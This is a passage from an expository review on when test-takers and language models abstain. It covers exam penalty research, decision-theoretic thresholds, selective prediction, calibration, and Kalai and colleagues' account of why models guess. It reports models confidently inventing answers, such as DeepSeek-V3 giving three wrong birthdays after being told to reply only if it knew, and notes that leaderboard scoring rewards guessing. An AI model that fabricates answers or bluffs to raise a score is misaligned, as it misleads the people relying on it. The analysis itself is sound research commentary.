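Students who had left many blanks did better in every year, especially the first, probably because they had been withholding answers they partly knew and so formula scoring had made them look less knowledgeable than bolder classmates. Van Wijk and colleagues had expected the largest effect among junior students, because they are less sure of what they know and have had less practice at deciding when to leave a question blank.

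Students varied a good deal within each year, and Van Wijk and colleagues sorted them into clusters with similar results. In the fifth year, the relationship was mostly negative inside the clusters, though positive for the year as a whole. One cluster of 236 fifth-years left few blanks and scored above average on the old test but slightly below average on the new one, perhaps because they had learned to exploit the scoring rule. It is hard to know how much weight to give the clusters, which are much less convincing than the overall pattern across the five years. The clustering used the adaptive scores themselves, which can distort the slopes inside a cluster, and the researchers had no information about the students' personalities. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as whether students could move freely between questions.

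A randomized experiment had more mixed results. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, tested 337 radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. Each resident answered one set of about 100 true-or-false questions with a "don't know" option and a one-point penalty for each wrong answer (formula scoring), and a second set with neither. Two groups took the sets under opposite conditions to cancel out differences in difficulty. After accounting for training length and other background factors, knowledge, as measured by the second set, explained 27% of the variation in formula scores, and the use of "don't know" explained another 8%. Among men with equal measured knowledge, those who answered "don't know" to 10 more questions per 100 had formula scores about 4 points lower.

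Ravesloot and colleagues conclude that formula scoring partly measures willingness to take risks. But their averages suggest that the residents as a group lost nothing by abstaining:

| Per 100 questions, average of both groups | Right | Wrong | Blank | Right minus wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "don't know" and a penalty | 52 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 73% |
| Without either | 66 | 34 | 0 | 33 | 66% |

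When the residents had to answer every question, they gave 28 more answers, and about half of these were right, no better than tossing a coin. Some residents may still have withheld good answers, but the average resident seems to have known when to stop answering. Part of the 8% could also reflect differences in knowledge. A set of 100 questions measures knowledge imprecisely, and residents who know less tend to leave more blanks, so the number of blanks may reflect differences that the second set missed. In the Dutch student data, the same imprecision would tend to hide the effect, so van Wijk and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence that penalties disadvantage cautious test-takers.

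Even with a penalty for wrong answers and the option to abstain, more than 1 in 4 of the residents' answers were wrong, on questions where random guessing would be right half the time. The residents were still in training, and the questions covered the whole of radiology.

In the radiology experiment, women chose "don't know" slightly more often than men, by about 3 questions in 100, but used it better, and there was no significant difference in final scores. Vanderoost and colleagues cite conflicting results from other research. In a study of Finnish university entrance exams, women skipped so many questions that they hurt their chances of admission, while another study found no significant difference in scores.

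### Are penalties worth the distortion?

One argument for penalties is that they discourage guessing. Guesses add luck to a score, so a test with fewer of them should rank students more consistently. (Testing specialists call this consistency "reliability," which is different from the per-claim reliability of answers.) On a scale where 1 is perfect, Ravesloot and colleagues found an average consistency of 0.74 with formula scoring and 0.62 with number-right scoring. In nine of ten comparisons, the number-right test would have needed between 33 and 230 more questions to be as consistent as the formula-scored test.

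Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues found the opposite. They gave 298 students from four Dutch medical schools two sets of 100 questions, one under each rule. Number-right scoring was more consistent on both sets, at 0.80 and 0.82 against 0.73 and 0.77 for scoring with penalties. The two studies used different statistical methods and different kinds of questions. Luck matters most when a question has only two options, and many of the Dutch students' questions had more. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues also left out first-year students, who would have had to guess most often. Penalties therefore probably help most when a test is far too hard for many of the people taking it.

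The economists Espinosa and Gardeazabal, whose work Vanderoost and colleagues summarize, accepted that penalties disadvantage risk-averse students. But they thought more accurate measurement justified this, and they argued for a higher penalty than usual. They found that the disadvantage fell mainly on students who knew little, whereas in the radiology experiment it was greater for those who knew more.

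Whether temperament distorts scores depends on what the test is for. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues note that one could argue knowledge is only useful to someone willing to use it. A doctor who never acts on a well-founded hunch is less useful than one who does, though acting on every hunch is dangerous. Van Wijk and colleagues would drop formula scoring if the aim is to track the growth of knowledge, but see a case for it, or for marks that depend on stated confidence, if the aim includes people's ability to judge their own limits.

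A comparison between people and language models has both aims, so it helps to test people under both conditions, as the radiology experiment did. Requiring an answer to every question shows how much people can get right, and letting them skip questions shows how often they are wrong when they choose to answer. Another option is to let people express doubt. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong and get partial credit if the correct one remains. When Vanderoost and colleagues tried a version of this with 683 medical students in Belgium, it led to fewer blank answers than ordinary penalties and probably less guessing, and the students preferred it.

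### What an error should cost

If the penalty is to reflect harm, it has to compare a wrong answer with no answer. Say that a right answer is worth 1 to the person who asked, a wrong answer costs W, and getting no answer costs S. Compared with silence, a right answer is then better by 1 + S and a wrong one is worse by W − S, so

L = (W − S) ÷ (1 + S)

The first argument for a low penalty is that unanswered questions also do harm, and even a little of that harm lowers the appropriate penalty considerably. If W is 3 and an unanswered question does no harm, the penalty should be 3 and the threshold 75%. If the harm from an unanswered question is 1, the penalty falls to 1 and the threshold to 50%. If not answering is as harmful as an error, as it may be for someone who must act at once and has nobody else to ask, there should be no penalty.

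Users can also check answers, as when a programmer runs a suggested line of code to see whether it works. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an unnoticed error loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. If checking subtracts 0.1 points and catches 90% of errors, a right answer is worth 0.9 and a wrong one loses 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 on average. Relative to the value of a right answer, the penalty drops from 9 to about 1.1, so the confidence threshold for answering drops from 90% to 53%.

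Partial knowledge is also useful. A list of three possible causes for a fault saves a mechanic time even if each one is probably wrong. A high penalty would suppress such answers unless the marking scheme gave credit for guesses presented as guesses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting every reply into correct, wrong or abstained is a simplification, and they would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess."

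The first reason for a high penalty is that some errors are hard to spot. If the check in the last example caught only 10% of errors, the loss from a wrong answer would be 8.2 and the penalty would be about 9.1, slightly higher than with no check at all. Language models are prone to such errors because their false answers are often as fluent and specific as their true ones. People may also ask because they lack the knowledge they would need to notice a mistake.

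A model's large number of users is not by itself a reason to penalize its wrong answers more heavily. Its true answers reach as many people as its false ones, so the ratio of harm to benefit need not change. But scale can make errors harder to correct. Unlike the eight chemists, people who have all consulted the same model may share its mistake, and if they repeat it in their writing, the next person to check may find several sources that agree. This is a reason for a higher penalty, but only for errors that spread faster than people correct them.

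The most familiar argument is that errors do more harm in some fields, such as medicine and law. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up the expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with making up the capacity limit of an elevator. But an elevator limit that is too low is a nuisance, while one that is too high can kill people.

High stakes don't always mean that a model should stay silent more often, though, because they can raise the cost of silence too. Much depends on who answers instead. Suppose that an unanswered question goes to a specialist who is right with probability s, that consulting her costs k points, and that an error by either of them costs L. The model should answer if

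p(1 + L) − L > s(1 + L) − L − k

or

p > s − k ÷ (1 + L)

If the specialist is right 95% of the time and asking her loses no points, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. If asking her loses half a point, the threshold is 70% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9. So a hospital with a pharmacist on duty may need a different threshold from a patient at home at night, even for the same question about a drug. The arguments for a high penalty seem strongest when the reader can't check the answer but can easily get a better one elsewhere.

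### A choice of value

Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the consequences. Most people accept that a right answer is better than no answer, and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models specify only this ranking. The ranking requires L to be greater than zero, but L could be 0.01 or 100.

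Skipper, in *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory*, shows how little follows from such a ranking. If a false belief is only half as bad as a true one is good, believing that a fair coin will land heads has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, which is better than suspending judgment. Almost everyone would agree that you should not believe something on the strength of a coin toss. Ruling it out requires assuming that error is worse than truth is good, or L > 1, and Skipper argues that assumptions strong enough to do this are surprisingly hard to justify. James left the balance to temperament. Skipper suspects that few philosophers today would rely so heavily on temperament, but thinks that James's challenge to them still stands.

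In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the American philosopher Isaac Levi treated accepting an answer as a gamble in which an inquirer risks error to gain information. A number q between 0 and 1 represents how bold she is. If a question has n equally informative possible answers, she rules out each one whose probability is below q ÷ n and suspends judgment among the rest.

Suppose a test taker who follows Levi's rule gives the four options of a question probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. With q = 1, she rules out every option below 25%, which leaves only the first. With q = 0.5, the cutoff is 12.5%, and she rules out only the last. With q = 0, she never rules out anything that is still possible. If she has to either name one option or abstain, the rule becomes an answer threshold of 1 − q(n − 1) ÷ n for a question with n options. For four options, q = 1, the boldest value the rule allows,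 gives a threshold of 25%, the same as formula scoring, the standard exam penalty. A q of 1/3 gives 75%, the same as a penalty of 3.

Two inquirers with the same evidence but different values of q can reach different conclusions without either reasoning badly. For Levi, how much risk of error to accept in exchange for information is a value judgment that the evidence does not determine. He meant a judgment about the aims of inquiry, which he kept separate from practical consequences. An examiner who sets L by estimating harm to patients also makes a value judgment, but a moral and practical one. The two kinds of judgment can differ, since a historian may reasonably require 95% certainty on a point that has no practical consequences.

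### Why no single penalty suits every use

A general-purpose language model answers questions for historians, programmers and patients, so any fixed penalty will be wrong for some of them. Kalai and colleagues make this criticism of the net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer and so rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. They consider it arguably better than plain accuracy, which rewards answering at any chance of being right, but not appropriate everywhere. A penalty that does not match the harm a wrong answer does can also rank models in the wrong order, favoring those that guess too much if it is too low and those that abstain too often if it is too high.

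Even within an ordinary range of penalties, two people can read the same results correctly and rank the model differently. If a wrong answer loses half as many points as a correct answer earns, the ten-field model scores 62.5 points per 100 questions, the panel 68.5 and the lone expert 14.5. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct answer earns, the model scores zero, below both the panel and the lone expert.

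Publishing the counts of right, wrong and blank answers lets readers apply their own penalty, but the new scores can mislead because test-takers decided when to answer based on the rule they thought applied. Students who guessed freely because wrong answers carried no penalty would look reckless if someone rescored their papers with a penalty of 3, although they might have left those questions blank if they had known. It is fairer to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, and to repeat the test at several penalties. One drawback, which they acknowledge, is that outside a test, users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model then has to judge from the question itself how much a mistake would matter.

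## Choosing which questions to answer: error rate against coverage

A model that can distinguish its strong answers from its weak ones can become more reliable without learning new facts, by withholding the weak ones. In this approach, called selective prediction, the model answers only the questions on which its confidence passes a chosen cut-off. This matters when comparing a model that answers every question with a person who skips some, because only the person has already filtered out weak answers.

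### Sorting answers by confidence

The model answers every question and attaches a confidence score to each answer. The examiner keeps the answers with scores at or above a cut-off and counts the rest as abstentions. The examiner then calculates the coverage and the risk, which is the share of kept answers that are wrong, or one minus precision. Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve. Some papers call this risk the error rate, but in the earlier sections the error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked.

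Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30, and the fourth, seventh and ninth are wrong.

| Cut-off | Answers kept | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| None | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

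Risk usually rises with coverage, though not at every step. Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 adds one right answer, so risk falls slightly.

One can get a confidence score from a language model by taking the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, asking it whether the answer is true, sampling several answers and checking whether they agree in meaning, or training a separate program to predict which answers are right. The choice makes a large difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared scores on three small open models and three sets of factual questions, withholding the same number of answers each time. On average, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong when they used word probabilities, compared with 85% when they used agreement between samples.

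### From Chow's rule to a guaranteed risk

C. K. Chow studied this idea long before language models, in papers from 1957 and 1970, starting with machines that recognize written characters. Chow's rule is to reject an item when the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. The answer threshold t comes from the same reasoning.

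El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow's solutions assume the underlying probabilities are fully known. They define coverage and risk for systems that learn from examples, and ask how much coverage such a system must give up if it must never be wrong. They assume that one of the rules the system is considering is perfectly correct. If the number of possible rules is finite, the system can avoid all errors by answering only where all the rules that fit its training examples agree. The share of cases it rejects then shrinks toward zero as the examples accumulate. If the number of rules is infinite, a system that must never err has to reject every case in some situations.

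Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, aimed for a small risk instead of zero. The user chooses a target risk and a small probability δ of missing it. The algorithm takes a sample of cases with known answers, sorts them by confidence and tries a cut-off in the middle. If k of the n answers above the cut-off are wrong, it finds the risk b that solves

Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

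The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers if the true risk is b. At any risk higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. If b is below the target, the algorithm lowers the cut-off to answer more cases, and otherwise it raises it. (It tries several cut-offs, so it divides δ by their number.)

In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv tested programs that label photographs but can skip some of them. One program was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to label them all. With a target error rate of 1%, it labeled 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. Researchers have since applied the same measures to language models.

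The formula also shows how little a short test can prove. The expert in the ten-field exam got 1 of 70 answers wrong in her own field, a precision of 98.6%. With δ at 5%, b is about 6.6%, so that result is compatible with a true precision of just over 93%.

### The 75% model at 70% coverage

The expert answered 70% of the questions in her field, and the model answered all of them and got 75% right. To compare the two at the same coverage, the examiner would keep only the most confident 70% of the model's answers. The precision of those answers depends on how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the upper limit in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* If every right answer ranks above every wrong one, precision is 100% as long as coverage is no higher than the model's accuracy on all the questions, and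 accuracy ÷ coverage beyond that.

| Model's coverage | Precision if confidence carries no information | Precision if confidence ranks answers perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 83% |
| 80% | 75% | 94% |
| 70% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

At 70% coverage, the model's precision could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 100%. To match the expert's 98.6%, the model would have to withhold 24 wrong answers and only 6 right ones. If it picked 30 answers at random, it would withhold 7 or 8 wrong ones on average.

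The model's 75% precision in the original exam could therefore reflect its answering every question rather than a lack of knowledge. When the expert had to guess instead of skipping questions, she scored barely higher than the model, so nearly all of her advantage came from choosing which questions to skip, which the model was never asked to do.

Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about comparisons between models. One model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower error rate and the second has the higher accuracy, but neither number shows which is better at abstaining, because the second might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. Even withholding answers at random lowers the error rate. At 70% coverage, it would reduce the ten-field model's error rate from 25% to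 17.5% without improving precision.

A fair comparison matches the model and the expert on either coverage or risk. To match risk, we lower the model's coverage until its precision equals the expert's, then count the questions it still answers. If the model reached 98.6% precision only at 40% coverage, it would give about 39 right answers per 100 questions, compared with the expert's 69. At matched coverage, lower risk can come from better answers or from better choices about which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues used this distinction to study models trained to abstain, and found that the models' advantage over a good separate filter came mainly from better answers.

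Matching risk measures what a model could do with a suitable cut-off, but people who use the model without one still get a wrong answer 1 time in 4. It also requires the examiner to know which answers were wrong, and nobody knows that about new questions. Representing the expert by a single point may also be unfair to her. If she gave a confidence for each answer, including her guesses, the examiner could draw her whole curve. The two curves might cross, with the expert ahead at low coverage and the model ahead at high coverage.

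### How well real models rank their answers

In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 test items on skills such as learning, attention and social cognition. For each answer, Cacioli also asked the model whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on that answer. The two replies together give four levels of confidence.

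| Precision | At 100% coverage | At 70% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 79.3% | 71.0% |

With perfect ranking, all four models would have reached 100% accuracy at 70% coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got about halfway there. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was almost useless, since it kept 97% of its answers and was right as often on those it withdrew as on those it kept.

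DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random selection would have. It kept 18% of its answers, of which only a quarter were right, and withdrew the rest, of which 98.6% were right. At 10% coverage its precision was 11%. The model may have swapped the meanings of "keep" and "withdraw". A ranking as consistently wrong as R1's is still very informative, because anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse it. The ten-field model's precision at 70% coverage could likewise fall below 75% if it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

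These results probably understate what the models can do, because with only four levels of confidence, most answers tie, and the choice among tied answers is arbitrary. Most of the items did not test factual knowledge, and the models might rank their answers better or worse on questions that do.

### Calibration and ranking

A good risk–coverage curve only requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration is a separate property, usually measured by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share that were right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect score of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. No cut-off could then separate its right answers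 from its wrong ones, as with the uniform 24% imagined for o4-mini.

A badly calibrated model can still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it assigns 52% confidence to every right answer and 51% to every wrong one, a cut-off between the two would remove all its errors.

Adjusting a model's confidence often does little for its precision at a given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot show that any adjustment that preserves the order of the answers leaves the curve of error rate against coverage unchanged, since the 70% of answers with the highest confidence, for example, are the same before and after. In their experiments on image labeling, the most widely used adjustment made confidence much better calibrated but hardly moved the curve. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which does change the order, improved the curve most.

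Calibration still matters, because it determines where on the curve a given threshold lands. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They then asked it whether each answer was true and converted its response into a probability. They kept answers above thresholds of 65% and 85%, and averaged coverage over the two. The raw probabilities were far too high, so the model answered 71.0% of the questions and got 35.7% of those wrong. After the probabilities were recalibrated on 500 other questions, coverage fell to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%. Recalibration left the answers ranked in the same order, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling which of its answers were right.

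### One number for a whole curve

Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. For a model with 75% accuracy, the area is 0.25 if its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, and about 0.03 if its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If two models have the same accuracy, the one with the smaller area ranks its answers better on average.

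When models differ in accuracy, the area under the risk-coverage curve reflects both how much they know and how well their confidence ranks their answers. Suppose model A has 90% accuracy and confidence that carries no information. Its risk is 10% at every coverage, so its area is 0.10. Model B has 75% accuracy, and its risk rises in a straight line from near zero at low coverage to 25% at full coverage, for an area of 0.125. Model A has the lower, and therefore better, area even though it cannot rank its answers. But someone who can accept a risk of at most 5% cannot use model A at any coverage, while model B can answer 20% of the questions within that limit.

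The area also gives a lot of weight to a few very confident errors, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticize in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. If the most confident of 100 answers is wrong, that error makes up all of the answers at 1% coverage, half at 2%, a third at 3%, and so on. It adds about seven times as much to the area as an error ranked fiftieth. This extra weight comes from dividing by very few answers and is unrelated to harm, though some users may want confident errors to weigh more. Traub and colleagues propose averaging the share of all cases that end in an undetected error, which is the error rate in the sense used here. An error ranked first then counts about twice as much as one ranked fiftieth. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six sets of images, using the new measure substantially changed the order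 of the scores on five.

Another common summary, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a ranking no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It measures only ranking, so a model that is right 10% of the time can have a higher AUROC than one that is right 90% of the time. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one is better throughout the risk–coverage plot if and only if it is better throughout the plot from which AUROC is calculated. Models and people rarely have equal accuracy in these comparisons, so reporting risk at the coverage the people chose is more informative.

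### Why a cut-off can fail on other questions

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the sample used to set the cut-off. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested what can happen when they don't, using BERT, a language model of that period, trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. When its confidence was 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on questions like those in its training but only about 45% on questions from other sources, such as news stories and trivia, so no single cut-off could suit both kinds of question.

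The effect was worst when Kamath and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model was underconfident on familiar questions and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, so weak answers to unfamiliar questions ranked above stronger answers to familiar ones. When 80% of its answers had to be correct, the model could answer 48% of the mixed questions. A separate program trained to predict errors, partly on questions from a third source, raised this to 56%. Perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. The separate program gave almost no advantage when all the questions came from one source.

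Later work on much more capable models suggests that the problem persists but varies in severity. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), cut-offs tuned on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, kept risk broadly in line with the targets on another such test, FactScore, although the curve was less favorable.

The ranking can also be good on one set of questions and poor on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a Qwen model's checks of its own answers with a score based on word probabilities. At 80% coverage, using the check instead of the score cut risk from 36.9% to 27.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On TruthfulQA, where the questions target common misconceptions, risk fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a different probability score did better than the check. A model that has learned a misconception may well judge it correct when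 asked to check. In Cacioli's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.97 on one group of tasks and 0.49, no better than chance, on another.

A model's precision at 70% coverage in one field is weak evidence of its precision at the same cut-off in another. People may have the same difficulty outside their own subjects, which is a reason to test them there too.

### A learned selector for Qwen3-14B

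Recalibration had not changed the order of Qwen3-14B's answers, so Terven and colleagues also trained a selector to produce a better order. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, and the researchers marked these 8,000 answers automatically. They then trained the selector, an add-on to the model, to predict from the question and the answer alone whether the answer was right. In the test, the original model wrote every answer, and the selector only determined which ones to show.

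They tested it on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions from which the selector had seen no examples.

| Test and threshold | Recalibrated confidence: coverage | Risk | Learned selector: coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, both thresholds | 20.2% | 23.0% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
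| NQ-Open, both thresholds | 10.7% | 63.6% | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| NQ-Open, 65% | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 85% | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. These figures combine different results at two thresholds. At the 65% threshold, both methods had almost the same coverage, so the fall in the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2% is the clearest evidence that the selector ranks answers better. Most of the gain in coverage came from the 85% threshold, where the older method showed only two answers out of 2,000, both right.

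The extra training labels alone do not explain the improvement. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 marked answers to readjust the model's original confidence, risk stayed at 23.0%. The selector's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the original confidence. They also tried training the answering model itself to abstain, but this gave no consistent gain.

The results on NQ-Open were much less encouraging. The selector still ranked answers better than the original confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But at the 65% threshold only 54% of its answers were right, and at the 85% threshold only 66% were. It had learned from TriviaQA how often answers at a given confidence level were right, and on NQ-Open answers at the same level were right less often. Under a scoring rule that matches the thresholds, it scored lower than a system that never answers.

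Some of that shortfall may be due to the automatic marking, which counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer. A review of 150 responses from the two tests found 40 correct answers that the marking had rejected, 19 of them on NQ-Open. With those corrections, the selector's average score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with a margin of error that includes zero. Most of the responses were not reviewed, so it remains unclear whether using the selector on unfamiliar questions is better than answering none of them.

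## Why language models guess, and experiments in telling them what errors cost

A selector like the one for Qwen3-14B hides wrong answers after a model has written them. Kalai and colleagues ask why models write so many. They released their argument as an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The first part is a mathematical claim about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. The second part is that the tests developers use afterward reward guessing, so developers have little reason to train models out of it.

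In the preprint's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Writing true text is at least as hard as recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing an error-free text with judging whether a text contains an error, a yes-or-no classification task that researchers have studied for decades. They show that a model that does badly at the classification must also make errors when it writes.

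Take all the plausible texts that a model might produce, and let V be the number of valid ones and E the number that contain an error. In the classification test, half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are erroneous texts picked at random. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1 ÷ E, we count the text as "valid," and otherwise as "error." Let m be the share of items that the model misclassifies in this way. Its error rate e when it writes is then at least

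e ≥ 2m − V ÷ E − δ

So the error rate is at least twice the misclassification rate, minus two corrections. The first, V ÷ E, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that have a probability above the 1 ÷ E cut-off.

The factor of two comes from how the test weights its items. Each erroneous text makes up 1 ÷ 2E of the test, but the model wrongly accepts it as valid only if it writes that text with a probability above 1 ÷ E, more than twice that share. The model can also wrongly reject valid texts by giving them too little probability. If δ is small, the missing probability has to go to other texts below the cut-off, nearly all of which are false.

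Suppose a model knows nothing about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There is 1 right date and 364 wrong ones, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the test counts them all as errors, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so m is 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model actually gets the date wrong 364 times in 365.

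### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific result, extending work by Kalai and Vempala. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once, a pretrained model should get birthdays wrong at least about 20% of the time.

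The reasoning goes back to a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird is of a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, many one-off birthdays in the training data are a sign that many other birthdays are missing from it. If s is the share of one-off facts and N is the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

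e ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The corrections matter for small collections. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the floor is 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable learning method can get the error rate down to roughly s, so the floor can't be raised much.

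The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each question has one right answer written in one way, and that the answers are random and unrelated to each other. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect most of these conditions to be worse in practice, which would make the floor an underestimate. They say later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between errors and one-off facts.

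Errors have other causes besides one-off facts. Invented references have been one of the best-known faults of language models, even though other texts usually mention a published book or article several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. Models are also poorly suited to counting letters, because they process text in chunks that usually contain several letters.

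### Why a model that abstains escapes the floor

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because of the δ term. Suppose the training data always give a date when someone asks for a birthday. Then all of the abstaining model's output is above the cut-off and none of the training text is, so δ is 1 and the floor on the error rate is below zero.

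Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ can improve its predictions by scaling up or down the probabilities above the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This refers to how often a model produces certain texts, while calibration elsewhere in this comparison refers to the confidence a model states. Later training can increase δ by making abstentions more common in the model's output than in its training text. The theorem therefore explains why errors arise in pretraining, but it does not show that a finished model must make them.

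However, abstaining reduces breadth. The OpenAI preprint cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues on a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

### What the leaderboards reward

Later training can teach models to abstain, but they still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the scores that developers compete on. They proved that guessing never scores worse than abstaining when only correct answers earn points. They examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common such scoring is. The benchmarks included GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs.

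Nine of the ten evaluations gave no credit for "I don't know." The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so abstaining could still score lower than making something up. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model can do well on that measure while still giving all its wrong answers.

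Some benchmarks already measure false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few more would have little effect if all the prominent ones still reward guessing. They also argue that web search and larger models won't make abstention unnecessary, because some questions, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, will stay unanswerable.

The survey is convincing about what leaderboards reward, but less convincing about whether this is why models guess. It covers only ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues did not change the scoring during a model's development to see the effect. Developers can also accept a lower score. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered in the researchers' test, although this put it behind o4-mini on accuracy. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, which could penalize wrong answers in its own training however leaderboards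 score them.

### Stating the penalty on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but adding the scoring rule to each question, as an open rubric. They tested this in February 2026 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The experiment tested whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing errors. With this method, a model answers the question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows this method's results when the question stated no scoring rule. The error rates were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

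| No rule stated | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Error rate | Error rate with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
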